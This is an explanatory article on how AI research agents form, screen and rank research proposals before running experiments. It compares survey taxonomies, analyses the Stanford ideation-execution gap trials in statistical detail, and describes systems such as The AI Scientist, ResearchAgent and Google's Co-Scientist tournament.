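# How AI research agents form and screen hypotheses before running experiments

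## What does an AI research agent decide before it runs an experiment?

An AI research agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools such as literature search and code to carry out several steps of research. Given a topic, an agent can read papers, suggest a hypothesis (a claim that evidence could support or count against), write code to test it, run the code and draft a paper on the results. Researchers call running the experiment *execution*. An agent can also execute a study in a simulator, with laboratory robots or with human participants.

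The AI Scientist, introduced by Chris Lu and colleagues in 2024, was an early system that combined all of these steps. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues, puts The AI Scientist's cost at roughly $15 per finished paper. It also describes FARS, a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

A language model can write research proposals much faster than anyone can test them. A *proposal* here is a hypothesis or a new method, with some account of how to test it. Testing one may take days of computing or months in a laboratory, and someone then has to interpret the results. Much of what an agent learns therefore depends on what it decides before any experiment: which findings to build on, which hypothesis to pursue, what to measure and compare, and whether to run the experiment at all.

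### One proposal, from first reading to first run

*AutoResearch* (EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, 2026) describes a research agent that worked on the machine-learning problem of matching aerial photographs with their captions. Researchers compare methods for this problem on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset and scoring rule. The dataset is the Remote Sensing Image Captioning Dataset (RSICD), and the score is mean recall, which reflects how often a search with a caption finds the right photograph and a search with a photograph finds the right caption. The baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat, scored 32.84.

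The agent first reads from a curated store of knowledge about the target field, along with new papers, code repositories, and posts on platforms such as X and Xiaohongshu by people with a record of spotting good methods early. It looks for items that contain a mechanism, meaning a reason why a method works that might also apply in another setting, and not just a report that a score went up.

Three language models then independently try to apply a promising item's mechanism to an unsolved problem in the target field. The developers let each model answer that there is no match, so that the system would not force every item it read into a proposal. Three reviewers assess each proposal, and at least two must approve it for it to proceed. They ask whether the borrowed mechanism makes technical sense, whether the method is simple enough for its effect to show, and whether a realistic experiment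 could test it. Two further checks look for outdated models or references and for proposals that make no real use of existing knowledge in the field. Last, the agent writes a plan whose first experiment is meant to show whether the direction deserves more resources. This half of the system outputs a pair $(h, p)$, where $h$ is a hypothesis and $p$ is a plan for testing it.

For RSICD, the surviving hypothesis was that retrieval would improve if the model matched images and text at finer and finer levels. The method first strengthens the match between the whole image and the whole caption. It then uses the text to select relevant local features of the image, and finally links the things named in the caption to their positions in the image. The plan was to add these components one at a time under a fixed evaluation protocol. When the agent carried it out, mean recall rose from 32.84 to 33.89,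 then 34.04, then 34.69.

The decision to add the parts separately made it possible to measure what each one contributed. The first component brought 1.05 of the 1.85 points and the second only 0.15, which is small enough that ordinary variation between training runs might explain it. Testing only the finished method would have hidden this difference. The rise in score is much weaker evidence about whether the reviewers chose well, since judging that would require results from the proposals they turned down.

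### Five stages, and what each hands on

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey from May 2026 with a confusingly similar name, sets choices like these in a general scheme. It divides automated research into five stages:

1. *Literature and research grounding.* The agent finds prior work, compares it and organises it. It hands on a body of evidence in which claims still point to their sources, with contradictions and limitations attached.
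2. *Hypothesis formation and planning.* The agent turns that evidence into candidate directions, breaks them into steps, judges their feasibility and ranks them. It hands on the few directions, with plans, that seem worth the cost of a test.
3. *Experimentation and tool use.* The agent carries out a plan in code, through scientific software, with laboratory equipment or under the eye of a human expert. It hands on run records, measurements, changed code and logs of what it did.
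4. *Feedback, validation and review.* The agent, or a person, repeats runs, compares results with baselines and looks for errors. What comes out is a decision to keep, revise or reject each result.
5. *Reporting and knowledge communication.* The agent writes up the results that survived, with links from each claim back to the data and code behind it.

Mistakes pass between stages as easily as evidence does. The survey gives the examples of a fabricated citation that distorts the picture of the literature and a misread paper that motivates an invalid hypothesis. By the third stage, the agent may be running a sound experiment on a question there was no reason to ask, a problem that better code would not fix.

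Experimental results should also inform the hypothesis. If the second component in the RSICD case had lowered recall, the sensible response might have been to form a new hypothesis about aerial images and a new plan to test it. According to *AutoResearch AI*, most current pipelines use results to shape the manuscript but not to revise the hypothesis. Even AI Scientist-v2, which searches over a tree of experimental branches, mostly looks for better implementations of a research direction it has already settled on.

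### The case for a separate planning stage

The survey argues that stage two matters because later experiments and checks are "only as meaningful as the proposals that survive this stage". An agent therefore needs a way to search among possible directions and select from them, not just a way to produce more ideas. The survey calls "disciplined scientific search" the unresolved bottleneck.

Language models write fluently, so a poor proposal can read as well as a good one. The agent then executes the proposal as given. Validation can establish that a result is repeatable, but repeating a run will not reveal that the question was trivial or the comparison irrelevant. To avoid wasting a run on a weak proposal, the agent needs a check beforehand. The survey places a gate at that point, with five considerations: support from evidence, novelty, feasibility, cost, and risk or safety.

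The same standard applies to every method of producing proposals, whether one model refines its own idea, several models criticise one another, the agent uses a map of scientific concepts to combine ideas, or it searches over many branches. Adding models to a discussion may just produce more text, and searching more branches helps only when the rule for cutting them has some scientific merit. This is the most useful part of the argument because it gives a reason to distrust the number of ideas a system produces as a measure of progress.

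*AutoResearch AI* claims that other surveys "increasingly" treat planning as a distinct stage for this reason, but neither of the two works it cites supports this claim well.

The first is Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI4Research*. Their taxonomy has five areas: comprehension of papers, literature surveys, scientific discovery, writing and peer review. None of them is planning. Everything between an idea and a result sits inside discovery, which they write as a chain of functions:

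$$f_{ED} \circ f_{TA} \circ f_{NSA} \circ f_{IM}$$

The chain, read from right to left, mines ideas, assesses their novelty and significance, analyses their theoretical soundness and then conducts experiments. The last function "makes plans and executes experiments", so planning is not a separate step. Chen and colleagues put two filters before the experiment and devote a subsection to forecasting results before running the test. A planning stage would include these parts, but they do not combine them into one or argue that the value of experiments depends on it.

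The second is *Agent4S* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a short paper that proposes five levels of automation, from a single automated tool to networks of AI scientists working across laboratories. It comes closer in one respect, since it lists "design of research plans" as a step before experimentation, but it gives no reason for this. The paper is also weak support for a claim about the field, because two passages that should give examples still have a drafting note saying that cases and references are needed.

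*AutoResearch AI* also cites the same two general overviews to explain why literature grounding matters and, with one more work, why execution matters. These overviews can show that people divide research into parts, but not that each part is the decisive one. The argument for planning may still be right, but its support has to come from its own reasoning and any relevant experiments.

### Where other surveys draw the lines

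Surveys disagree about where planning belongs in the research process, which suggests that it is not a naturally separate stage. *From Hypothesis to Publication* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses three stages and counts experiment design as part of validating a hypothesis. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses four stages and groups experimental planning with execution, but it also lists planning among the general abilities that a scientific agent needs at every stage.

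| Source | Division of the work | Where planning an experiment falls |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoResearch AI* | Grounding; hypothesis formation and planning; experimentation; validation; reporting | With hypothesis formation, before execution |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hypothesis formulation; hypothesis validation; publication | Inside validation |
| Wei and colleagues | Hypothesis generation; planning and execution; analysis; synthesis, validation and evolution | With execution |
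| Chen and colleagues | Comprehension; survey; discovery; writing; peer review | Inside discovery, as part of conducting the experiment |
| Kong and colleagues | Creation; writing; validation; dissemination | No stage of its own; spread over idea generation and coding |
| Zheng and colleagues | Question; content; research plan; experimentation; data processing | A step of its own |
| EvoMap's *AutoResearch* | Idea generation; idea execution | At the end of idea generation |

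The same word can also mean different things in different rows. Zhou and colleagues use "validation" to mean testing a hypothesis, by experiment or by proof. *AutoResearch AI* uses it to mean checking the results of a completed experiment. Kong and colleagues use it for peer review and the authors' replies, after the paper is written. A claim that agents are weak at "validation" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which survey the word came from.

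The order of the stages also varies. Kong and colleagues list idea generation before literature review, while *AutoResearch AI* starts with the literature. This difference is mostly in how methods are classified, since Kong and colleagues include methods that retrieve papers under idea generation. They also note that the stages do not follow a strict sequence.

These schemes are ways of sorting tasks, so no experiment could settle which one is correct. Nor could an experiment settle the part of the argument for planning that says an experiment can only test the proposal it is given. That is true by definition, whether the agent is good or bad.

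Other parts of the argument make claims about the world, and these could turn out false:

- Weak proposals get through to execution often enough to waste a serious share of the budget.
- Mistakes made early grow as they pass through later stages, as Kong and colleagues warn that they can.
- Proposals that look strong on paper often weaken when someone implements them, which Kong, Sun and colleagues, in an earlier version of *AI for Auto-Research*, call the ideation–execution gap.
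- A reviewer, human or machine, can tell good proposals from bad ones before the run, well enough to repay the cost of looking.

The last claim matters most. If nobody can predict which ideas will work, careful planning only delays the experiments that would have given the answer, even if the first three claims are true.

EvoMap's results don't establish whether screening proposals before running experiments helps. In the developers' own evaluation, auditors of the RSICD work confirmed 5 problems in the records of EvoMap's *AutoResearch*, against 11 to 27 for the other autonomous research systems. All of the systems received the same research objective, but *AutoResearch* also uses independent reviewers during execution, who judge the evidence without seeing the reasoning of the agent that produced it. Those reviewers could account for the entire difference. Isolating the effect of planning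 would require giving two copies of an agent the same budget and the same checks on results, and letting only one of them screen its proposals first.

Planning and execution also overlap in practice. The first experiment in an EvoMap plan is a real run, but the system uses it to decide whether to go on, and later results can lead it to continue, revise, scale up or stop. A small pilot like this is execution by any ordinary definition, but it is also part of *screening*, the selection of which proposals to run in full. It is therefore more useful to separate decisions by whether the agent has to make them before it commits most of its resources.

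### Three requirements for a proposal

*AutoResearch AI* wants the proposals that leave the planning stage to be "evidence-aware, operationalizable, and worth testing", and elsewhere asks that they be "rejectable". It uses these words in passing, and they need pinning down before anyone could apply them. Take the second component of the RSICD method as an example and suppose that an agent first puts it like this: *recent work shows the value of local detail, so a model with better local understanding may retrieve aerial images more effectively.* It sounds reasonable, and it fails all three requirements. (The findings and thresholds in the repaired versions below are invented for illustration.)

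A proposal is *evidence-aware* when it links to identifiable prior findings, including those that count against it. Citing only "recent work" does not meet this standard. A passing version would name the paper in which local features raised recall on everyday photographs and state by how much. It would also name a second paper in which the gain vanished on images full of near-identical objects, which is relevant because an aerial photograph of a suburb is such an image. The second finding changes the test by giving the agent a reason to report crowded scenes separately.

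A proposal is *operationalisable* when someone could turn it into named measurements, comparisons and steps that the available resources allow. "Better local understanding" cannot be measured, and "more effectively" does not specify a comparison. The repaired version adds text-guided selection of local features to the baseline model, keeps the training data and evaluation protocol fixed, trains each model five times, and compares mean recall on RSICD. It also states that the ten training runs fit within the computing budget, since a clear proposal might still need more computing than is available.

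The original proposal does not meet the third requirement, that it be *rejectable*, because the word "may" makes it compatible with either a rise or a fall in recall. In a version that passes, the agent drops the claim that this component helps on RSICD unless the average over five runs beats the baseline by at least half a point. That version also includes grounds for not starting the experiment at all, such as a published study that has already tested the same component on the same benchmark.

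Meeting one requirement does little to ensure that the others are met. For example, an agent can cite twenty relevant papers in support of an experiment that no laboratory could perform, or write correct code for a comparison whose result was published years ago.

### Two ways to reject a proposal

That repaired version contains two kinds of rejection that are easy to confuse. The first happens when the experiment's result counts against a proposal. A proposal is *refutable* if some possible result would do so, which depends on how the proposal is worded and what the test measures. The second happens before the run, when a reviewer or a rule turns the proposal down on stated grounds such as cost, duplication, danger or lack of support in the literature. *AutoResearch AI* means the second kind when it asks that directions be rejectable before an agent commits resources. Rejection by results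 belongs to its validation stage.

A proposal can have either property without the other. A plan to retrain a very large model from scratch with one setting changed may be refutable, yet a reviewer may refuse it because the answer would not be worth the cost. Conversely, a panel with full power to refuse a vague proposal may approve it because it sounds good, and the experiment then runs even though no result could count against the claim. The two senses are connected only in that a competent screen would refuse a proposal that no result could refute.

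EvoMap's *AutoResearch* separates the decision to reject a proposal from the verdict on its hypothesis. A "no match" answer, or fewer than two favourable reviews, ends a proposal before any experiment is run. After a run, the system can close the project and record the hypothesis as supported, falsified or inconclusive. Only "falsified" means there is evidence against the hypothesis. A rejection at the review stage reflects some reviewers' opinions of the proposal, and the hypothesis remains untested and may well be true.

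When a screen lets a bad proposal through, the agent spends resources on a run but can learn from the disappointing result. When a screen rejects a good proposal, the experiment is never run, so nobody discovers the mistake unless someone later tests a sample of the rejected proposals.

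## Do proposals that look good hold up when they are carried out?

Two linked studies from Stanford University are the most direct published test of whether expert ratings of a proposal hold up after it is carried out. In 2024, experts rated written research proposals. In 2025, other researchers carried out some of those proposals, and a new group of experts rated the finished projects.

### How the ideas looked on paper

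Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one research idea each. Every idea had to concern prompting, which means finding better ways to word or structure a language model's input, and had to fit one of seven topics, such as mathematics, coding or social bias. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, wrote competing ideas on the same topics. It retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200, which the agent ranked by comparing them in pairs.

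The study compared three sets of 49 ideas: human ideas, the agent's own top picks, and agent ideas that the first author chose by hand. A language model rewrote them all in a uniform style to hide who had written them. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where any idea came from. They gave the agent's top picks 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. These picks scored slightly lower than the human ideas on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher on expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13), but chance could easily explain both differences.

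The set-up favoured the agent in one respect. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the agent sampled many ideas while each human contributed only one. The 49 human authors ranked their submissions, on average, in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, and 37 of them came up with theirs during the study. The reviewers were therefore comparing the best of a very large pool with fairly ordinary human ideas.

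### The execution trial

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 study. The organisers randomly assigned each researcher an idea from their preferred topics, without revealing whether it came from an AI or a human. In total, 24 ideas came from AI and 19 from humans. The researchers had three months to submit their code and a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust experimental details but not substantially change the proposed method.

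Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project. They used a form close to the one from 2024. The main difference was that they judged effectiveness from the actual results, whereas the 2024 reviewers had to predict it.

| Score (1–10) | AI ideas: before | After | Change | Human ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
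| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. The drop in the AI ideas' scores is called the ideation–execution gap. The average AI project scored between 3 and 5 for effectiveness. On the review form, 3 means that a method is mostly on par with its baselines, and 5 means that its results are mixed. The human projects also did poorly, with an average overall score of about 4, where 6 marks a paper just good enough for a major conference.

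### Why the fall is significant and the final difference is not

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure (for effectiveness, *p* = 0.003). But when each idea counts once, the two groups' final scores do not differ significantly on any measure (for effectiveness, *p* = 0.27).

Si and colleagues also report an analysis that counts each review separately, in which the human projects score significantly higher on every measure except novelty. That analysis treats four or five reviews of one project as if they were reviews of different projects, which overstates the sample size, so the analysis that counts each idea once is safer. Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that the trial lacks the statistical power to confirm it.

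Their explanation for the contrast is that ideas vary a great deal in quality, and that subtracting each idea's earlier score removes this variation. This would be a good explanation if ideas that scored well before also tended to score well after. Suppose that scores before and after have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the change is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{after} - \text{before}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

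This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. For effectiveness, Si and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas, so subtracting the earlier score adds noise.

The better explanation is that the test on changes measures a larger quantity. The difference between the two groups' changes is the AI ideas' lead before execution plus the human ideas' lead after it. For effectiveness:

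$$1.83 = \underbrace{(6.00 - 4.83)}_{\text{AI lead before: } 1.17} + \underbrace{(4.78 - 4.13)}_{\text{human lead after: } 0.66}$$

(The parts are rounded.) Most of the effect comes from the AI ideas losing the lead they had on paper. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the ratings on paper overstated the quality of the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were actually worse.

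### Did the highest-rated ideas do best?

Screening can work even when scores fall on average, as long as the proposals keep the same order. If every proposal lost two points, a reviewer could still pick the best ones by their original scores. In this trial, the proposals mostly did not keep their order.

For the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 for the overall score. For the human ideas, the correlations were −0.08, 0.21, 0.02 and 0.16, in the same order. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation.) AI ideas with higher excitement scores as proposals tended, if anything, to get lower excitement scores as finished projects.

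These correlations are too imprecise to show that expert screening is useless. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to be beyond roughly 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, and none of these is that large. Noise in the ratings also pulls correlations toward zero. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, which agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports better agreement, with a correlation of 0.56 between two experts who scored the same 50 proposals, but that still leaves a lot of disagreement.

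The AI ideas in the trial had already been selected from thousands of candidates. A screen might be good at removing hopeless proposals but poor at ranking the rest, and the trial could reveal only the poor ranking, because nobody carried out the ideas that the agent had rejected. Si and colleagues suggest training models on past results to predict which ideas will work, which would at least avoid relying on a handful of readers.

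### What changed between the proposal and the paper

The executors changed the AI ideas about as often as the human ones, which is some evidence against the possibility that their changes spoiled the AI ideas. Si and colleagues logged every change and found 74 across the AI ideas and 56 across the human ones, or 3.1 and 2.9 per idea. All of them concerned details of the experiment: the datasets, models, metrics, baselines or exact prompts.

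Some AI ideas had to be repaired because they assumed data or model access that was not available. One proposal called for a set of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the social and linguistic labels the experiment needed. A third named a baseline that requires access to a model's internals, but its models were available only through an interface that hides them. Someone could have caught each of these problems by checking what was available before the project began.

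For six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, the executors replaced a proposed evaluation by people, such as native speakers or cultural experts, with automatic scoring to save time and money. This was the change most likely to have hurt the AI ideas. A 2024 reviewer of one proposal had said that its analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution, but a reviewer of the finished project complained that without manual evaluation it was hard to tell whether the outputs had really improved. Yet when Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas, the average fall in effectiveness for the remaining AI ideas was 1.92 points, slightly more than with the six included.

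The reviewers' comments explain the fall better. In 2024, many reviewers wrote as if the method would work. One said of an AI idea that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the experiments had been run, almost all reviewers discussed the results, which were often poor. For example, a method for producing more empathetic replies did not clearly beat a simple prompt asking for empathy.

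Reviewers also found problems largely unrelated to whether the method worked. They objected that one project did not use the same metrics as earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest baselines, and that a third method needed too much computing. When they read the proposals, they had almost entirely overlooked weak baselines, missing ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), heavy computing needs and poor generality. A reviewer who checks for these faults can spot several of them in a specific plan, but it is much harder to tell from a plan that a plausible method will do no better than a simple one.

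The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment does not make an idea less original. Reviewers in the trial could count papers published up to December 2024 as prior work, so newer papers may have made some ideas less novel, but the human ideas faced the same cutoff and their novelty scores did not fall. Changes in novelty scores correlated strongly with changes in the overall score (0.81). Perhaps disappointing results led reviewers to score every criterion lower. A finished paper may also make it easier to recognise a familiar method under an unfamiliar name.

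### Other explanations for the gap

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, because a high score is often partly luck. Nobody selected ideas for the trial by their 2024 review scores, which removes the most obvious cause of this effect. But a random draw of 24 ideas can still score high by chance, and this one seems to have. The executed AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness in the 2024 reviews, against 5.48 for all of the agent's top picks and 5.57 for the set chosen by hand. The executed human ideas averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for the full human set.

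Using the average scores of the full sets of ideas as the starting point gives a rough estimate of the effect of regression to the mean. The AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness shrinks from 1.83 points to between 1.04 and 1.13, depending on which AI set is used. Chance in which ideas were selected could therefore account for about two-fifths of the extra fall. This may be too large a correction, since the executed AI ideas could really have been better than the rest. For novelty, the extra fall barely changes, from 1.04 points to between 0.93 and 1.09. Regression to the mean therefore probably exaggerated the gap but is unlikely to have created it.

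Differences between the executors are harder to rule out. The people who carried out AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, against 113 for human ideas, but they had published more (a median of 11 papers against 5) and knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave the two groups identical average scores for code quality and nearly identical ones for faithfulness to the idea. None of this suggests that the AI ideas were carried out carelessly, but each idea had only one executor, so a weak result could reflect the person as much as the idea. When the executor is a model, the choice of model can matter a great deal. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), the share of one model's ideas that led to a completed run on one task fell from 84% to 42% when a different model wrote the code.

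Dropouts add some uncertainty, since 23 of the 66 people who started did not finish. According to Si and colleagues, one had an idea too vague to carry out and the rest left for personal reasons. But people sometimes give personal reasons for leaving projects that are going badly. If that happened here, the completed projects are probably somewhat better than the full set would have been.

Reviewers may also have held finished papers to a stricter standard than ideas. The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness but lost 0.63 points overall, which suggests such a shift. If the stricter standard lowered both groups' scores equally, it doesn't explain why the AI ideas lost 1.35 points more than the human ideas. It could explain part of that gap if reviewers had originally given the AI ideas more credit for promised results, but the lesson for anyone who screens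 proposals would be the same.

The trial did not let executors change the method, so it measured how well first drafts hold up. Li and Chen (2026) argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. Human and AI drafts might improve by different amounts if executors could revise them freely. Li and Chen also ran a blind comparison, which suggests that text alone can mislead. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who saw only the final text preferred an untested rewrite of an idea to the version the researchers had carried out. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no results to go on.

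### Newer models and other fields

The trial covers 43 projects, one kind of research and one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. Prompting experiments are unusually cheap, and Si and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to ideas that need complex modelling or large-scale data collection. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated its full design, in which experts rate human and AI ideas before and after they are carried out, with newer models or in another field, though several studies from 2026 do part of this.

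Most AI-written proposals are never carried out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, using only literature from before 2026, and compared them with papers that researchers published that year. Expert reviewers, who were blinded, rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. In 2024, by contrast, experts expected AI ideas to work at least as well as human ones. But the 2026 comparison is harder on the models, because the published papers describe ideas that had already held up when carried out, whereas the human ideas in 2024 were untested.

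Outside computing, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Each scientist judged AI hypotheses about a puzzle from their own recent paper. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended mainly on how likely they thought it was to be true, which mattered more than twice as much as novelty. But in the 2024 study, the reviewers' overall scores followed novelty more closely than expected effectiveness. The AI ideas had their clearest lead in novelty, which experts may value less when they imagine doing the work themselves.

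Plans may also hold up differently from ideas when they are carried out. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) describes a blind review of 32 proposals for eight projects that experts had conceived. Human reviewers judged the AI-written proposals to be no worse than the expert-written ones. The AI only had to plan the projects, not choose them, and nobody then carried out the plans.

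*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 from two leading journals. The AI papers scored 2.23 standard deviations lower on the quality of ideas and 0.90 lower on execution, and Li attributes about 71% of the total difference to ideas. This fits the suspicion that ideas are the weak point, but the study did not compare scores for the same ideas before and after they were carried out. Language models did all the scoring, and they judged ideas from summaries of the abstracts and introductions of finished papers, which authors write once they know their results. Also, only the human papers had passed a demanding selection by journal editors.

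Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) came closest to an execution test with recent models in *The Alien Space of Science*. They built a system that looks for combinations of methods that fit together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to try. For comparison, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose novel and feasible combinations from the same catalogue. People rated the resulting ideas, and an automated research pipeline then carried out some of them and wrote reports for blind evaluation. The new system's ideas only matched the average human rating of the strongest competitor's, but its reports did better in the blind evaluation. The study included no ideas written by people, so it cannot show whether newer models have closed the gap that Si and colleagues found.

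## How do research agents produce and compare proposals?

The AI ideas in the Stanford studies all came from a single agent, but other agents work differently. *AutoResearch AI* sorts them into four approaches: a single controller drafts and refines a proposal, several agents make and criticise proposals, an agent assembles proposals from structured parts of earlier papers, or an agent searches many branches and prunes them. The survey names a strength and a weakness of each approach but gives no measurements, so evidence for these has to come from the individual systems.

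### The AI Scientist's idea loop

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple loop. The developers give the system one or two example ideas and a small working program, such as code that trains a model to generate two-dimensional shapes. A language model writes a new idea, revises it over several rounds of self-criticism and adds it to an archive. The next prompt includes the archive, so each idea can build on the earlier ones. The loop runs about 50 times.

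The model writes a title and an experiment plan for each idea, then scores its own idea out of 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In the sixth round of one run, it proposed splitting a network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail. It gave this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both novelty and feasibility. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such scores tend to be too high. The model then searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to published work. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports that most such pipelines use a novelty check of this kind to decide which ideas receive computing time.

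This loop rejects few ideas. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, 146 of 154 ideas across three topics passed the check. The design also called for adding reviews of finished papers to the archive so that later ideas could benefit from earlier results. Lu and colleagues instead generated all the ideas at the start to save time, and they saw no drop in the papers' average review score. The comparison was informal, but it showed no benefit from the feedback.

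In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the system keeps this loop for projects that start from existing code and adds a second version that needs no starting code. The new version first drafts something like a paper's abstract, with a problem, a method and an expected result, and searches the literature while forming the idea. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) presents this as a way to get beyond small modifications of an existing program.

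Yamada and colleagues compare different language models and different amounts of computing, but they do not compare the new idea generator with the old one in their main results. They still list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the common failures. When they prepared three papers for a workshop, people picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

### One controller drafts and refines

*ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the controller more source material and adds reviewers. The system starts from one recent, well-cited paper and adds papers connected to it by citation, choosing those with the most similar abstracts. It then consults a table of *entities*, which are named concepts such as a technique or a gene. The table records how often pairs of entities appear together in the titles and abstracts of about 50,000 papers. The system retrieves entities that often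 appear with those in the chosen papers but are missing from the chosen papers themselves. For example, if "database" is common in medical papers but rare in papers about blood, the system might suggest it for a proposal about blood.

GPT-4 then writes the proposal in three steps:

$$p = f(L), \qquad m = f(p, L), \qquad d = f(p, m, L)$$

Here $L$ is the retrieved literature, $p$ the problem, $m$ the method and $d$ the experiment design. Fifteen reviewing agents assess the proposal, one for each of five criteria on each of $p$, $m$ and $d$. The controller then rewrites the proposal based on their reviews, and the cycle repeats. The system keeps the latest revision and has no step for abandoning an idea or comparing it with rival ideas.

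This system has the clearest ablation of the four approaches. Baek and colleagues removed the related papers or the entities, or replaced them with random ones, and compared average scores out of 5:

| Version | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.18 |
| Random entities | 4.41 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| No entities | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Random related papers | 4.35 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
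| No related papers | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Neither | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.92 |

Both sources helped, and the related papers helped more. But random entities gave a third to two-thirds of the benefit of relevant ones, so some of the gain may come from giving the model extra material, whether or not it is relevant. The choice of model mattered more than either source. GPT-3.5's problems scored 3.56 without the extra sources and 3.58 with them, while GPT-4's scored 4.20 without them.

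Ten researchers who judged ideas generated from their own papers also preferred the full system to the versions with less literature. Their judgments are better evidence than scores from GPT-4, which also wrote the ideas. The evidence for the reviewing agents is weaker because they used the same criteria as the GPT-4 judge. Scores rose over the first three rounds of revision and then levelled off, but the improvement may show only that a model can revise a text to fit criteria it has been given.

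### Several agents compete in a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist generates many hypotheses and makes them compete. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system that starts from a scientist's goal, such as explaining a mechanism behind the nerve disease ALS, along with any constraints. A supervisor agent then shares out the work:

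1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. A reflection agent reviews them. A quick review discards obviously flawed hypotheses, a fuller one adds a literature search, and a third breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their ratings. The leading hypotheses get a debate of several turns, and the others get a single-turn comparison.
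4. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from existing ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.
5. A meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

The scientist receives a ranked list and chooses what to test.

The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each hypothesis enters with a rating of 1200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ give A an expected score of

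$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ controls how far one match can move a rating. Suppose that a new hypothesis at 1200 meets one at 1300, and that $K$ is 32, a common value in chess that is assumed here for illustration. The newcomer's expected score is 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the ratings become 1220 and 1280. If it loses, it drops only about 12 points, and they become 1188 and 1312. An upset moves the ratings more because it is more surprising.

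A language model picks the winners in this tournament, so a high rating means that the model often picked that hypothesis over others.

Gottweis and colleagues report several ablations. The evolution agent raised the average automated quality score from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10. When matches used a simple comparison prompt, the model tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second, and the debate format reduced this bias. Their summary of the ablations does not include a comparison between the whole system and a version without the tournament.

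They also found that later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, on average over 203 research goals. This could be a real improvement, but the meta-review agent passes on criticisms from the matches, so later hypotheses may just be better suited to the judge.

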